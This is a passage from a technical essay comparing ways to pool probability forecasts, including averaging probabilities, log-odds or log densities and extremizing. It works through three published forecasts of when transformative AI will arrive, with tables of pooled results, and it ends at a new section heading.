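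Averaging the log-odds for each period separately gives different answers. For 2031–2050, probabilities of 39%, 28% and 45% pool to 37.0%. The other results are 20.5% for arrival by 2030, 19.0% for 2051–2100 and 13.1% for later or never. These four figures add up to only 89.7%, although exactly one of the four outcomes must happen.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* uses a simpler version of this problem as its first argument against the rule. Exactly one of the events A, B and C will happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. The odds pool gives each event about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. A commenter replied that one can rescale the results to sum to 100%. The author objected that the probability of A would then depend on whether anyone had also asked about B and C.

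Pooling cumulative probabilities avoids the contradiction for arrival dates, because every other probability follows from F(t) by subtraction. But it treats "arrival by year t" as the basic question. Pooling the probabilities of separate periods and rescaling the results gives the density pool, which is generally a different distribution.

### Why average log-odds

One reason to use odds is that they treat an event and its opposite alike. Pooled odds of 0.258 for arrival by 2030 correspond to a probability of 20.5%. Pooling the forecasts of "no arrival by 2030" gives odds of 1/0.258, or 79.5%, so the two probabilities sum to 100%. The geometric means of the plain probabilities are 18.1% for arrival and 70.1% for no arrival, which sum to only 88.2%. Dividing 18.1% by 88.2% also gives 20.5%, so for a yes-or-no event, rescaling the geometric means to sum to 100% is another way to calculate the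 odds pool.

A second reason comes from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. Under this rule, the new log-odds equal the old log-odds plus a number that measures the strength of the evidence. If several forecasters start from the same log-odds and see different evidence, averaging their final log-odds gives the same result as adding the average strength of their evidence to the log-odds they started from. Neyman and Roughgarden offer this as an interpretation of logarithmic pooling.

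However, the odds pool averages evidence rather than adding it up. For the two forecasters whose independent clues each justify 80% and together justify 94%, the odds pool stays at 80%, as does the linear pool. The interpretation explains why log-odds are a natural scale for evidence, but it does not show that averaging is the right way to combine it.

The logarithmic score, which gives a forecaster a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability they gave to what happened, provides a third reason. If transformative AI arrives by 2030, the three models have an average penalty of 1.71 and their odds pool has a penalty of 1.58. If it does not, the penalties are 0.36 and 0.23. The odds pool therefore improves on the models' average by 0.126 in either case. The linear pool improves on that average by 0.36 if the technology arrives by then but by only 0.05 if it does not, so its guaranteed improvement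 is smaller. This comparison treats "arrival by 2030" as a single yes-or-no question, so it doesn't show that the odds pool has the largest guaranteed improvement when the whole arrival-date distribution is scored.

### Medians and extremeness

For two forecasts with equal weights, the linear pool and the odds pool always have the same median. The linear pool reaches 50% when F₁ + F₂ = 1. The odds pool reaches 50% when its odds are 1, which happens when the product of the two forecasts' odds is 1:

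F₁F₂ / ((1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)) = 1

Multiplying out gives F₁F₂ = 1 − F₁ − F₂ + F₁F₂. The F₁F₂ terms cancel, leaving F₁ + F₂ = 1, which is also the condition for the linear pool to equal 50%. The same steps with "greater than" in place of "equals" show that one pool is above 50% exactly when the other is. Someone who only wants the median of two equally trusted forecasts can use either rule.

With three forecasts, the medians of the two pools can differ. Suppose that three forecasts give 95%, 30% and 24% for arrival by 2040. They average 49.7%, so the linear pool reaches its median after 2040. Their log-odds are +2.94, −0.85 and −1.15, which average +0.31, so the odds pool gives 57.8% and reaches its median by 2040. On the probability scale, the 95% forecast is 45 points above even odds, and the other two are together 46 points below. The log-odds scale stretches the distance from 50% to 95% much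 more than the distances to 30% and 24%, so the 95% forecast outweighs the other two combined. The medians can also differ for two forecasts with unequal weights, since a forecast with a weight of two thirds acts like two identical forecasts with a third each.

These results help to test a common claim, that averaging log-odds always gives a more extreme answer than averaging probabilities, where "more extreme" means further from 50%. For two forecasts with equal weights the claim is true. Let m be the average of their log-odds and d half the difference between them. Using the hyperbolic functions sinh and cosh, the distances from 50% are:

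Odds pool: |sinh m| / (2 cosh m + 2)

Linear pool: |sinh m| / (2 cosh m + 2 cosh d)

Since cosh d is 1 when the forecasts agree and larger when they differ, the linear pool is never further from 50% than the odds pool.

The claim is also true for any number of forecasts, with any weights, if they are all on the same side of 50%. The curve that converts log-odds into probabilities is S-shaped. Above 50% it flattens as it rises, so converting the average of the log-odds gives a higher probability than converting each one and averaging the results. Below 50% the curve bends the other way, and the odds pool is lower. The forecasts for 2100 are all above 50%, so the claim holds for them.

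The odds pool is usually more extreme than the average, but it can be less extreme when forecasts fall on both sides of 50%. For example, forecasts of 95%, 20% and 20% have an average of 45%, five points below even odds, and an odds pool of 51.4%, 1.4 points above. The two methods can therefore also differ on which outcome is more likely.

### A formula for log-logistic forecasts

The pool has a simple formula when the forecasts are log-logistic, meaning that the odds of arrival within t years of some starting date are (t/aᵢ)^bᵢ under forecast i. The odds equal 1 when t = aᵢ, so aᵢ is the median waiting time. The exponent bᵢ is the steepness, and a larger bᵢ concentrates the forecast more narrowly around its median.

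The log-odds of such a forecast are bᵢ(ln t − ln aᵢ), a straight line when plotted against ln t. A weighted average of straight lines is another straight line, so the pool is log-logistic too, with steepness b and median a given by:

b = w₁b₁ + … + wₙbₙ

ln a = (w₁b₁ ln a₁ + … + wₙbₙ ln aₙ) / b

The pool's steepness is the weighted average of the forecasts' steepnesses. The logarithm of its median is also a weighted average, taken over the logarithms of the forecasts' medians, with each forecast weighted in proportion to wᵢbᵢ, its weight times its steepness. If two forecasts have the same weight wᵢ and one is twice as steep, its median therefore counts twice as much.

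For example, suppose one forecast has a median of 10 years and a steepness of 4, and another has a median of 40 years and a steepness of 1. With equal weights, the pool has a steepness of 2.5 and a median of 13.2 years. If both forecasts were equally steep, the pooled median would be 20 years.

| Years from the start | 10% | Median | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep forecast | 5.8 | 10 | 17 |
| Shallow forecast | 4.4 | 40 | 360 |
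| Linear pool | 5.4 | 13.2 | 160 |
| Odds pool | 5.5 | 13.2 | 32 |

Two equally weighted forecasts always have the same median under the linear pool as under the odds pool, so the steeper forecast pulls both pools' medians toward its own. The pools differ at late dates. The linear pool gives a 10% chance that the technology will take more than 160 years, while the odds pool puts the same chance on its taking more than 32 years.

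The steep forecast's extra influence is justified if its narrower distribution reflects better knowledge, but not if it reflects overconfidence, which produces the same shape.

The formula is less reliable for the three AI models. Counting years from 2020 and matching each model's 10% date and median gives a steepness of about 2.1 for biological anchors, 3.7 for the Direct Approach and 2.5 for Davidson. With equal weights, their effective shares in setting the median are therefore 25%, 45% and 30%. The formula gives a median of 2036, more than five years earlier than the median from the published points.

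Most of the error comes from the Direct Approach. A log-logistic curve that passes through 10% in 2025 and 50% in 2029 would reach 99% by 2050, but the published figure is 85%. According to Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, growth in spending and algorithmic efficiency slows as each approaches an assumed limit, so simulated runs that don't meet the requirement early can take much longer. The formula shows how steepness affects the pool, but it can't replace the year-by-year calculation when forecasts depart from a log-logistic curve in this way.

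### Spread and late dates

Disagreement between forecasts widens the linear pool but need not widen the odds pool. In the log-logistic formula, the pool's steepness does not depend on the forecasts' median waiting times, so two equally steep forecasts produce an equally steep pool however far apart their medians are.

When the forecasts are bell curves, disagreement between them can make the pool narrower than either one. For the earlier pair centred on 2035 and 2055, the odds pool's 80% interval runs from about mid-2040 to mid-2049, or nine years, compared with about thirteen for either forecast alone. The odds pool gives an 84% chance of arrival in 2040–2050, compared with 16% in the linear pool and 68% from averaging the dates.

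The pool is narrower than the original forecasts because a bell curve has thin tails, so its log-odds change faster further from its centre. In 2045 both forecasts are two standard deviations from their centres, where their log-odds climb steeply, so their average does too. Logistic curves resemble bell curves but have somewhat fatter tails, and their log-odds climb at a constant rate, so pooling them would give a curve exactly as wide as the originals. The odds pool's confidence in the middle decade therefore depends on the exact shape of the tails, which forecasters often choose for convenience.

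The same tendency helps when the forecasters have different information. In the earlier example of two calibrated forecasters who each know half of what determines the date, the odds pool's 80% interval contains the true date 91% of the time, which is closer to 80% than the linear pool's 96% but still too high. The rule does not adjust the interval to the correct width. *Forecast combinations* reports Gneiting and Ranjan's warning that pools of this general family may not be flexible enough to achieve calibration.

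The effect on late dates is easiest to see through the survival probability Sᵢ(t) = 1 − Fᵢ(t), the probability that the technology has not arrived by year t. In the linear pool, the survival probability is the arithmetic mean of the Sᵢ. In the odds pool it is:

S = ΠSᵢ^wᵢ / (ΠSᵢ^wᵢ + ΠFᵢ^wᵢ)

The symbol Π means the product of the terms for all the forecasts. Far in the future, if every forecast's probability of arrival, Fᵢ, is nearly 1, the denominator is too. The odds pool's survival probability is then close to the geometric mean of the Sᵢ.

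A geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean of the same numbers, and it is much smaller when they differ by large factors. The three AI forecasts have survival probabilities of 22%, 9% and 11% in 2100. Their arithmetic mean is 14% and their geometric mean is 13.0%, while the odds pool gives 13.1%, so the choice of pool hardly matters. The two log-logistic forecasts differ much more. After 100 years, the steep one leaves a 0.01% chance that the technology has not arrived, and the shallow one leaves 29%. The linear pool gives 14%, and the odds pool gives 0.6%.

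The linear pool's tail eventually shrinks only as fast as the shallow forecast's, whereas the odds pool's tail shrinks at a rate between those of the two forecasts. Someone preparing for a possible very long wait would plan quite differently depending on which rule they used, even though both give a median of 13.2 years.

### Sensitivity to extreme forecasts

The odds pool preserves differences between small probabilities that the linear pool nearly erases. Suppose an outsider gives an event a 10% chance and a better-informed insider gives it 1 in 1,000. The linear pool is 5.05%, and the odds pool is 1.04%. If the insider had given 1 in 10,000, the linear pool would barely change, to 5.005%, but the odds pool would fall to 0.33%. When two forecasts have equal weight, dividing one forecast's odds by 10 divides the pooled odds by the square root of 10, about 3.2.

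*No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) credits Abbas with a result that helps explain this. The logarithmic pool is the forecast with the smallest average Kullback–Leibler divergence to the experts' forecasts. This divergence measures the extra logarithmic penalty an expert should expect to incur if the pool's probabilities are correct. If the pool gave 5% to an event that the insider considers a 1 in 10,000 chance, the insider's expected penalty would be large, so the pool that minimizes the average divergence gives the event a much lower probability.

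The same sensitivity makes the rule vulnerable to a bad forecast. If biological anchors had given 0.07% for arrival by 2030 instead of 8%, the odds pool would have dropped from 20.5% to 5%. The linear pool would have dropped only from 26% to 23%, and could never go below 23% however small that probability became. *Average probabilities, not log odds* emphasises that an unreliable source can move an average of log-odds by any amount, but an average of many probabilities only slightly.

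The essay also disputes the assumption that an extreme probability must reflect strong evidence. For example, two experts might predict the exact sequence of 20 coin flips. One gives every sequence the same chance, about one in a million. The other gives one sequence 10%. The second expert seems to know something remarkable about the coin, even though the first gave that sequence a far more extreme probability. An extreme probability is a sign of strong evidence only if it is far from the probability an uninformed person would have started with.

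Two examples in comments on the essay show that the same probabilities can call for opposite treatment, so no formula based only on those numbers can handle both cases correctly. In the first, nine people give a lottery ticket a 1 in 100 million chance of winning and a tenth gives it 1 in 10. The linear pool is about 1%, which would make the ticket an implausibly good buy, while the odds pool is about 1 in 20 million. In the second, ten people estimate the chance that someone will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine say 1 in 100 million, based on the length of the sequence. The tenth looks it up, finds that every known variant of the COVID-19 virus contains it, and says 1 in 10. The odds pool is again about 1 in 20 million, which effectively discards the only informed estimate.

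Extreme forecasts tend to be better informed in some cases. Another commenter simulated experts who follow the same unfolding evidence but stop watching at different, randomly chosen times. Those who stop later know more, and on average their probabilities are closer to 0 or 1. Averaging log-odds gave better forecasts than averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings, because it gave the late observers more influence without anyone having to identify them. The three AI models don't match this simulation well. The Direct Approach is newer than biological anchors, but the two mainly differ in how they estimate the compute requirement and how fast they expect effective compute to grow.

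The essay's last objection is that the expected benefit of preparing for an event is proportional to its probability, not its log-odds. When the outsider's forecast is 10%, moving the insider's from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 cuts the pooled probability, and with it the expected benefit of preparing, by about two thirds. If the outsider might have good reasons for the 10%, that possibility matters far more to the decision than which of the two figures the insider gives. The argument is strongest when one forecaster is right and the other is simply mistaken, and weaker when the insider's forecast already accounts for the outsider's reasons.

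This sensitivity is greatest when a forecast gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1. A forecast of 0 has odds of 0 and makes the pooled probability 0, whatever its weight and whatever the other forecasts give. A forecast of 1 has infinite odds and makes the pooled probability 1. If one forecast gives 0 and another gives 1, the pool is undefined. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls the effect of a zero a veto and considers it an advantage of the rule, since each member of a group can block an outcome they find unacceptable. A veto makes sense for preferences, but in forecasting it lets one person who is wrongly certain override everyone else.

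Forecasts that count simulated runs, such as the Direct Approach and Davidson's model, can easily produce probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. In *Monte Carlo analysis*, which lists the results for Davidson's model, 1% of runs reach full automation before late 2025, and none do before some earlier date. If arrival by a given date has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the model, the estimate from 1,000 runs will usually be 0, and the odds pool for that date will then also be 0.

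Before Epoch AI stopped rescaling the Direct Approach distribution in January 2024, the model's probability of arrival by 2100 was exactly 100%. An odds pool that included that version would also have given 100%, even though biological anchors left a 22% chance of later or no arrival. The linear pool would have given 89%.

The usual fix is to replace zeros and ones with values slightly above zero or below one or, when there are many answers, to trim the most extreme. But the choice of replacement value affects the result. If a forecast has a weight of one third, replacing its zero with 0.01% instead of 0.1% divides the pooled odds by about 2.2.

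## Averaging the logarithms of the densities

The odds pool works on cumulative probabilities, while the density pool works on densities. For each date t, the density pool raises every forecast's density to the power of its weight, multiplies the results, and rescales the whole curve so that the total probability is 1:

f(t) = f₁(t)^w₁ × f₂(t)^w₂ × … × fₙ(t)^wₙ / Z

Z is the area under the product before rescaling. Taking logarithms gives ln f(t) = w₁ ln f₁(t) + … + wₙ ln fₙ(t) − ln Z, so the rule averages the log densities, apart from a constant. When the forecasts give probabilities for separate periods, those probabilities replace the densities and Z is a sum. Z is at most 1 because a weighted geometric mean never exceeds the weighted arithmetic mean, and the arithmetic mean of the densities has a total area of 1. Rescaling fails only if Z is 0, which happens when there are no dates that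 every forecast considers possible.

For a continuous quantity such as a date, logarithmic pooling normally means averaging the logarithms of the densities. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*, a survey by Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022), and *Bayesian Inference for the Weights in Logarithmic Pooling*, by Carvalho, Villela and colleagues (2023), both define it this way. Much of logarithmic pooling's appeal to statisticians comes from its agreement with Bayesian updating, which a later section covers.

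Both the odds pool and the density pool average log-odds, but the odds pool uses the odds of arrival by a given year against arrival after it, while the density pool uses the odds of arrival in one period against arrival in another. For example, the three AI forecasts give odds of 8 to 39, 57 to 28 and 13 to 45 for arrival by 2030 against arrival in 2031–2050. The geometric mean of those odds is 0.49, which is also the ratio of the density pool's probabilities for the two periods.

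As a correction added to *Aggregating forecasts* points out, the pools agree when there are only two possible outcomes, because there is only one comparison to make. With more outcomes they generally differ. The probability of "after 2030" is the sum of the probabilities of several periods, and taking the geometric mean of the forecasts' sums generally gives a different result from adding up the geometric means for each period.

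### The three forecasts with equal weights

The geometric means of the forecasts for the four periods add up to 85.6%, so the last step divides each of them by 0.856.

| | By 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 18.1% | 36.6% | 17.9% | 13.0% |
| Density pool | 21.1% | 42.8% | 20.9% | 15.1% |
| Odds pool | 20.5% | 45.1% | 21.3% | 13.1% |
| Linear pool | 26.0% | 37.3% | 22.7% | 14.0% |

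Adding up the periods, the density pool gives 63.9% for arrival by 2050 and 84.9% by 2100.

The density pool assigns 15.1% to "later or never", compared with the linear pool's 14.0%, so logarithmic pooling does not always shrink a tail. The geometric mean of the forecasts is below their average in every period, but rescaling then raises all four figures by 17%. The forecasts for the last period, 22%, 9% and 11%, are fairly close in proportion, so their geometric mean is only 7% below their average and rescaling lifts it above the average. For arrival by 2030, the geometric mean is 30% below the average, so the pooled figure is lower than the linear pool's even after rescaling. Compared with the linear pool, the density pool moves probability towards the periods for which the forecasts are closest in proportion, whether early or late.

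Hölder pooling, which Koliander and colleagues describe, includes rules between the linear pool and the density pool. It raises each density to a power α, averages the results, takes the 1/α power of the average and rescales. It equals the linear pool when α is 1 and approaches the density pool as α approaches 0. With α at one half, the four figures are 23.4%, 39.9%, 22.1% and 14.5%.

### Bell curves

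If every forecast is a bell curve, the density pool is one too. Its formula uses precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. For forecasts with means μᵢ and variances σᵢ², the pool has mean μ and variance σ² given by:

1/σ² = w₁/σ₁² + … + wₙ/σₙ²

μ = σ² × (w₁μ₁/σ₁² + … + wₙμₙ/σₙ²)

The pool's precision is the weighted average of the forecasts' precisions. Its mean is the average of their means, each weighted by the forecast's weight times its precision. Suppose one forecast is centred on 2035 with a standard deviation of five years, and another on 2055 with a standard deviation of ten. The first has four times the precision, so with equal weights it counts four times as much towards the pool's mean.

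| | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 2045 | 12.7 years |
| Average of the dates | 2045 | 7.5 years |
| Density pool | 2039 | 6.3 years |

The density pool's variance depends only on the forecasts' own variances, unlike the linear pool's. It is at least as large as the smallest of them and no larger than their average.

Pooling the earlier pair of forecasts, centred on 2035 and 2055 with standard deviations of five years, therefore produces a bell curve centred on 2045 with the same standard deviation. Averaging the dates produces the same curve. The probability of arrival in 2040–2050 is 68% under this curve, although it is only 16% under each forecast.

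The peak is in the middle because the log density of a bell curve falls with the square of the distance from its centre. The pooled density is therefore highest at the date where the squared distances from the two centres have the smallest sum. The year 2045 is two standard deviations from both centres, so its squares sum to 8. The year 2035 is at one centre but four standard deviations from the other, so its squares sum to 16.

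Rescaling hides how poor this compromise is. The area under the product is only 0.135, so rescaling multiplies the curve by 7.4. If the later forecast were centred on 2135, the area would be about 2 × 10⁻²², but the pool would still be a bell curve with a standard deviation of five years, now centred on 2085, with no sign that the two forecasts were a century apart.

Carvalho and colleagues prove more generally that if the logarithm of every forecast's density is concave, meaning its curve never bends upwards, then the logarithm of the pooled density is concave too. A distribution with this property cannot have separate peaks. They also prove that no pooling rule other than logarithmic pooling always preserves this concavity.

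The result does not cover forecasts with fat tails. If the two forecasts keep their centres and standard deviations but have tails that fall off exponentially on both sides, the density pool has a flat top from 2035 to 2055, and the probability of 2040–2050 is 37% instead of 68%. With much fatter tails, such as those of the Cauchy distribution, two widely separated forecasts produce a density pool with two peaks. The probability of the middle decade therefore depends on the shape of the tails, as it does with the odds pool.

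A single peak between two forecasts can be the right answer. In an example from Pettigrew and Weisberg's *Geometric Pooling*, two people start with no idea how often a coin lands heads. One sees 70 heads in 100 tosses, and the other sees 30 heads in a different 100. The linear pool of their distributions for the coin's long-run frequency of heads has two peaks, near 30% and 70%, but someone who had seen all 200 tosses would have a single peak at 50%. The density pool also has a single peak at 50%, although it is too wide, with a standard deviation of about 4.9 percentage points instead of 3.5. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that the density pool matches what someone would believe after seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses, so it averages the two samples instead of adding them together.

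The result is similar for the two calibrated forecasters who each know half of what determines the arrival date. The density pool's 80% interval contains the true date 93% of the time, compared with 96% for the linear pool and 91% for the odds pool.

Biological anchors and the Direct Approach differ mainly in their assumptions, so they are not much like separate samples of tosses. If one set of assumptions is right, there is no particular reason to favor the dates between the two forecasts. Those dates are more plausible if both models are partly wrong, for example because the true growth rate lies between the rates they use.

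### One zero is enough

The density pool also has a veto, which applies to each date separately. If one forecast with a positive weight gives a date zero density, so does the pool. As Carvalho and colleagues warn, a single expert can therefore rule out large parts of the range.

A single forecast can veto a period more easily in the density pool than in the odds pool. If a forecast gives no probability to arrival in 2060–2065 but some to arrival both before and after, the density pool gives those years no probability. The odds pool can still give them some, because that forecast's odds of arrival by each date in the gap are neither zero nor infinite, and the other forecasts' odds rise during it.

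Simulated forecasts can easily contain such gaps. The Direct Approach assigns a 6% probability to arrival in 2051–2100, or about 0.12% a year. In a simulation of 1,000 runs, that is an average of 1.2 runs a year. If the runs fall at random, about 30% of the years in that period will have none, and a density pool calculated year by year would assign zero probability to arrival in those empty years. Smoothing the simulated distribution first would avoid this.

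A zero probability does no harm when it reflects something the forecaster has observed. In another of Pettigrew and Weisberg's examples, two observers start with probabilities of 1/3 for two heads, 1/3 for two tails and 1/6 for each mixed sequence. Someone then tosses a coin twice. One observer sees only that the first toss was heads, and rules out the two sequences that begin with tails. The other sees only that the second toss was tails, and rules out the two that end with heads. The density pool correctly puts all the probability on heads followed by tails, while the linear pool gives that sequence only 1/3. But Pettigrew and Weisberg point out that forecasters who share such detailed probabilities have already revealed what they saw, so it would be easier to ask them.

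Very small probabilities have nearly the same effect as zeros. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, one expert gives the first of three outcomes 0.04% and divides the rest equally between the other two. A second expert does the same but gives the 0.04% to the second outcome. The density pool gives the third outcome 94.6%, though neither expert gave it more than 50%. This is reasonable if both experts are calibrated, because each has strong evidence against a different outcome. If either expert is overconfident, the pool turns that expert's mistake into near certainty about the third outcome.

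### The smallest average divergence

For a yes-or-no event, the odds pool has the smallest average Kullback–Leibler divergence to the forecasts. For a whole distribution, the density pool does. For a distribution q and a forecast p over the same periods, this divergence is:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q ln(q/p)

The sum runs over the periods, where q is the pool's probability for each period and p is the probability from one of the forecasts. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, because it weights each period by q alone.

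The divergences from the density pool to the three AI forecasts are 0.05 for Davidson, 0.11 for biological anchors and 0.31 for the Direct Approach, with an average of 0.155. This average equals −ln Z, where Z is the 0.856 from the rescaling step. For any other candidate q, the average divergence to the three forecasts is 0.155 plus the divergence from q to the density pool, so no candidate has a lower average than the density pool.

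Koliander and colleagues show that reversing the direction gives the linear pool, which minimises the average of KL(p‖q). This measure weights each period by the forecasts' own probabilities, so it heavily penalises a pool for leaving out dates that are likely under some forecast. The linear pool therefore covers all of those dates. The density pool's measure heavily penalises putting probability on dates that some forecast nearly excludes. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares the linear pool to a logical "or" and the density pool to a logical "and". That description has limits, because the density pool still produces a confident answer from the bell curves centred on 2035 and 2055, which barely overlap.

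The density pool's logarithmic penalty is also 0.155 lower than the models' average penalty, whichever of the four periods the technology arrives in. The linear pool's advantage over that average is larger for arrival by 2030, but only 0.02 for arrival in 2031–2050. No other forecast can guarantee an advantage of more than 0.155, because it would need a higher probability than the density pool in every period, and its probabilities would then sum to more than 1. Razafindralambo and colleagues prove that Hölder pools with equal weights never score worse than the average forecast if α is between 0 and 1, but sometimes do outside that range.

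The average penalty is easy to beat when one forecast is far off. If the technology arrives in 2035, the two bell curves have an average penalty of 6.5 and the density pool has a penalty of 4.5, but the linear pool's is only 3.2. If it arrives in 2045, the density pool does better than the linear pool, with a penalty of 2.5 compared with 4.5. The guarantee provides no information about which of these cases is more likely.

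### The answer depends on how outcomes are grouped

In the density pool, merging the first two of the four periods changes the chance of "later or never", though it should not. The forecasts for arrival by 2050 are 47%, 85% and 58%, with a geometric mean of 61.4%. Pooling this merged period with the remaining two gives 66.5% by 2050, 19.4% for 2051–2100 and 14.0% for later or never, compared with 63.9%, 20.9% and 15.1% before the merger. Merging all the periods up to 2100 leaves a yes-or-no question, and the chance of later or never falls to 13.1%, the same as in the odds pool. The linear pool gives 14.0% throughout, so whether the density pool gives later or never a higher chance than the linear pool depends on how the periods are divided.

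Merging periods either raises their combined share of the pool or leaves it unchanged. It has no effect if every forecast divides the merged period in the same proportions, but here the proportions differ greatly. Biological anchors puts 8 of its 47 points before 2030, while the Direct Approach puts 57 of its 85 there. Splitting a period lowers its geometric mean by more when the forecasts disagree more about how probability is divided within it. The theorem on eventwise independence implies that every nonlinear rule that leaves identical forecasts unchanged depends in some way on how time is divided into periods.

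The simplest demonstration is the three-event example in Alex Mennen's *Average probabilities, not log odds*, in which each expert favours a different event. Pooling each event separately gives each one 32.5%, while pooling all three together gives each one a third. The experts divide "not A" differently, with ratios of B to C of 1 to 1, 2 to 1 and 1 to 2. If all three experts had divided it equally, either method would have given A 32.5%.

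Sevilla's *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox* traces the discrepancy to a problem with measuring evidence for merged outcomes. For each detailed outcome, evidence has a definite strength, which is how probable the evidence would be if that outcome were true. The strength for a merged outcome is an average that depends on how likely each of its component outcomes was beforehand. A commenter gives the example of a coin that may be fair, two-headed or two-tailed. Seeing heads is evidence against a fair coin for someone who thinks the only alternative is a two-headed coin, but evidence for a fair coin for someone who thinks the only alternative is a two-tailed one.

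The three AI forecasts have the same problem. Suppose a discovery is three times as likely to occur if the technology will arrive by 2050 as it is otherwise. Learning of it would multiply the odds of arrival by 2030 by 1.6 under biological anchors, 1.5 under Davidson and 1.3 under the Direct Approach, because the forecasts place different shares of their post-2030 probability in the years up to 2050. The odds of arrival by 2030 alone do not show that difference. Sevilla advises pooling the forecasts over detailed outcomes before merging those outcomes, but he leaves open how detailed they should be. Another commenter attributes the apparent paradox to a common mistake in calculating the probability of the evidence under a merged outcome.

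One reply is that we can simply rescale. This means fixing one set of mutually exclusive outcomes and adding their probabilities to get every other probability. Pettigrew and Weisberg build this into their definition by defining the pool only relative to a specified set of outcomes. The resulting probabilities are then consistent with one another.

Mennen objects that the probability of A would then depend on which other questions someone asked, and that asking about B and C as well can only raise it, whatever the experts say. Treating the extra answers as evidence about A doesn't justify the increase, because if people know in advance that new information will raise a probability and never lower it, they should have raised it already.

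The reply is more convincing for arrival dates than for arbitrary events, because the dates themselves are an obvious set of outcomes, but it doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose two forecasters both give a 50% chance of arrival by 2040. If it does arrive by then, one forecaster gives a 90% chance that company X is the developer and a 10% chance that company Y is, while the other gives the reverse. Pooling the dates alone gives 50%. Pooling the three outcomes "X by 2040", "Y by 2040" and "later" gives only 37.5% for arrival by 2040. The disagreement about who will build the technology has lowered the pooled probability that it arrives by 2040, even though both forecasters gave the same probability. Leaving the developer out avoids this result, but it depends on a judgment that dates are the right level of detail.

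### Years and log years

Although the density pool depends on how outcomes are grouped, it does not depend on the scale used to measure time. This matters because forecasters often work with the logarithm of the waiting time. Let x be the number of years from some starting date. A small step in ln x covers x times as many years as an equal step in x, so a density of fᵢ(x) per year becomes x fᵢ(x) per log year. Pooling the converted densities gives, before rescaling:

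(x f₁)^w₁ × … × (x fₙ)^wₙ = x^(w₁ + … + wₙ) × f₁^w₁ × … × fₙ^wₙ

When the weights sum to 1, the first factor is x. The result is the same as pooling in years and then converting the pool to log years, so every event has the same probability either way. If the weights summed to 2, an extra factor of x would shift probability towards later dates.

Mennen proved this in a comment on Sevilla's essay, for two equally weighted forecasts and any smooth, strictly increasing change of scale. He was asking whether logarithmic pooling implicitly assumes that all outcomes start out equally likely, which might have explained the three-event example. Outcomes that are equally likely per year are not equally likely per log year, so such an assumption should have made the two calculations disagree. Since they agree, he attributed the example entirely to the experts' different ways of dividing "not A".

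Averaging dates gives different results depending on whether they are measured in years or log years. Suppose two forecasts are bell curves in log years, with the same spread and medians of 10 and 40 years. Averaging their dates in years gives a median of 25 years, and averaging them in log years gives 20. Averaging the logarithms of the densities gives a median of 20 years on both scales.

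## Pushing the pooled forecast away from a baseline

None of the averaging rules adds up independent evidence. Suppose two forecasters start at even odds on whether transformative AI will arrive by 2050, and each finds an independent piece of evidence that triples the odds. Each forecast rises to 3 to 1, or 75%, so any average of the two is also 75%. Both pieces of evidence together justify odds of 9 to 1, or 90%.

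Extremizing pools the forecasts and then moves the result further from a baseline, ideally the probability the forecasters started from. On the log-odds scale the formula is:

L* = L₀ + d(L − L₀)

The adjusted log-odds are L₀ + d(L − L₀), where L is the average log-odds of the forecasts, L₀ is the log-odds of the baseline and d is the extremizing factor. A factor of 1 leaves the odds pool unchanged, and a factor of 0 returns the baseline. In the example, L is ln 3 and L₀ is 0, so a factor of 2 gives 2 ln 3, which is the log-odds of 90%. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, a factor equal to the number of forecasters is exactly right when their evidence is independent given the outcome.

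When the baseline is even odds, L₀ is 0 and the formula multiplies the pooled log-odds by d. Using that shortcut when the baseline isn't even odds can be worse than not extremizing at all. If the two forecasters had started at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, the same evidence would have brought each of them to 3 to 9, or 25%, and both pieces together would have justified 9 to 9, or 50%. Doubling the distance from the baseline in log-odds gives 50%, but doubling the log-odds of 25% gives 10%, which is where the forecasters started.

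In *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2019) define extremizing as moving a forecast further from the base rate. It rains in Phoenix on about 10% of days, so a 40% forecast of rain there is more extreme than a 30% forecast, even though it is closer to 50%. They point out that several well-known extremizing methods either assume a baseline of 50% or leave the baseline out.

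### The three forecasts with a factor of 1.4

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, derived a factor that depends only on the number of forecasters, k:

d = k(√(3k² − 3k + 1) − 2) / (k² − k − 1)

For two forecasters the factor is 1.29 and for three it is 3(√19 − 2)/5, or 1.415. It approaches √3, about 1.73, as the number grows. Applying it to the odds pool of the three AI forecasts, with an even-odds baseline, gives:

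| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-odds | −1.35 | +0.65 | +1.89 |
| Multiplied by 1.415 | −1.92 | +0.91 | +2.68 |
| Odds pool | 20.5% | 65.6% | 86.9% |
| Extremized odds pool | 12.8% | 71.4% | 93.6% |

The extremized probability for 2100 exceeds 91%, the highest of the three forecasts. An average can't fall outside the range of the forecasts, but a probability based on their combined evidence can.

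Multiplying the log-odds by d raises the pooled odds O(t) to the power d, so the result is still a valid arrival-date distribution. The median stays the same because the odds there are 1, and 1 to any power is 1. If d is above 1, the odds get smaller in years before the median, where they are below 1, and larger in years after it, where they are above 1. This reduces the chance of very early arrival and the chance of very late arrival or none.

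The extremized forecast reaches 10% when the odds pool reaches 17.5%, and 90% when the odds pool reaches 82.5%, so its 80% interval is the odds pool's 65% interval. The extremized forecast reaches 90% by about 2090, while the odds pool reaches it only after 2100. For log-logistic forecasts, extremizing multiplies the steepness by d. For the earlier pair of forecasts, whose medians are 10 and 40 years, the odds pool has a median of 13.2 years and reaches 90% at 32 years. Extremizing by the factor for two forecasts brings the 90% date forward to 26 years and leaves the median unchanged.

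### Baselines that change with the year

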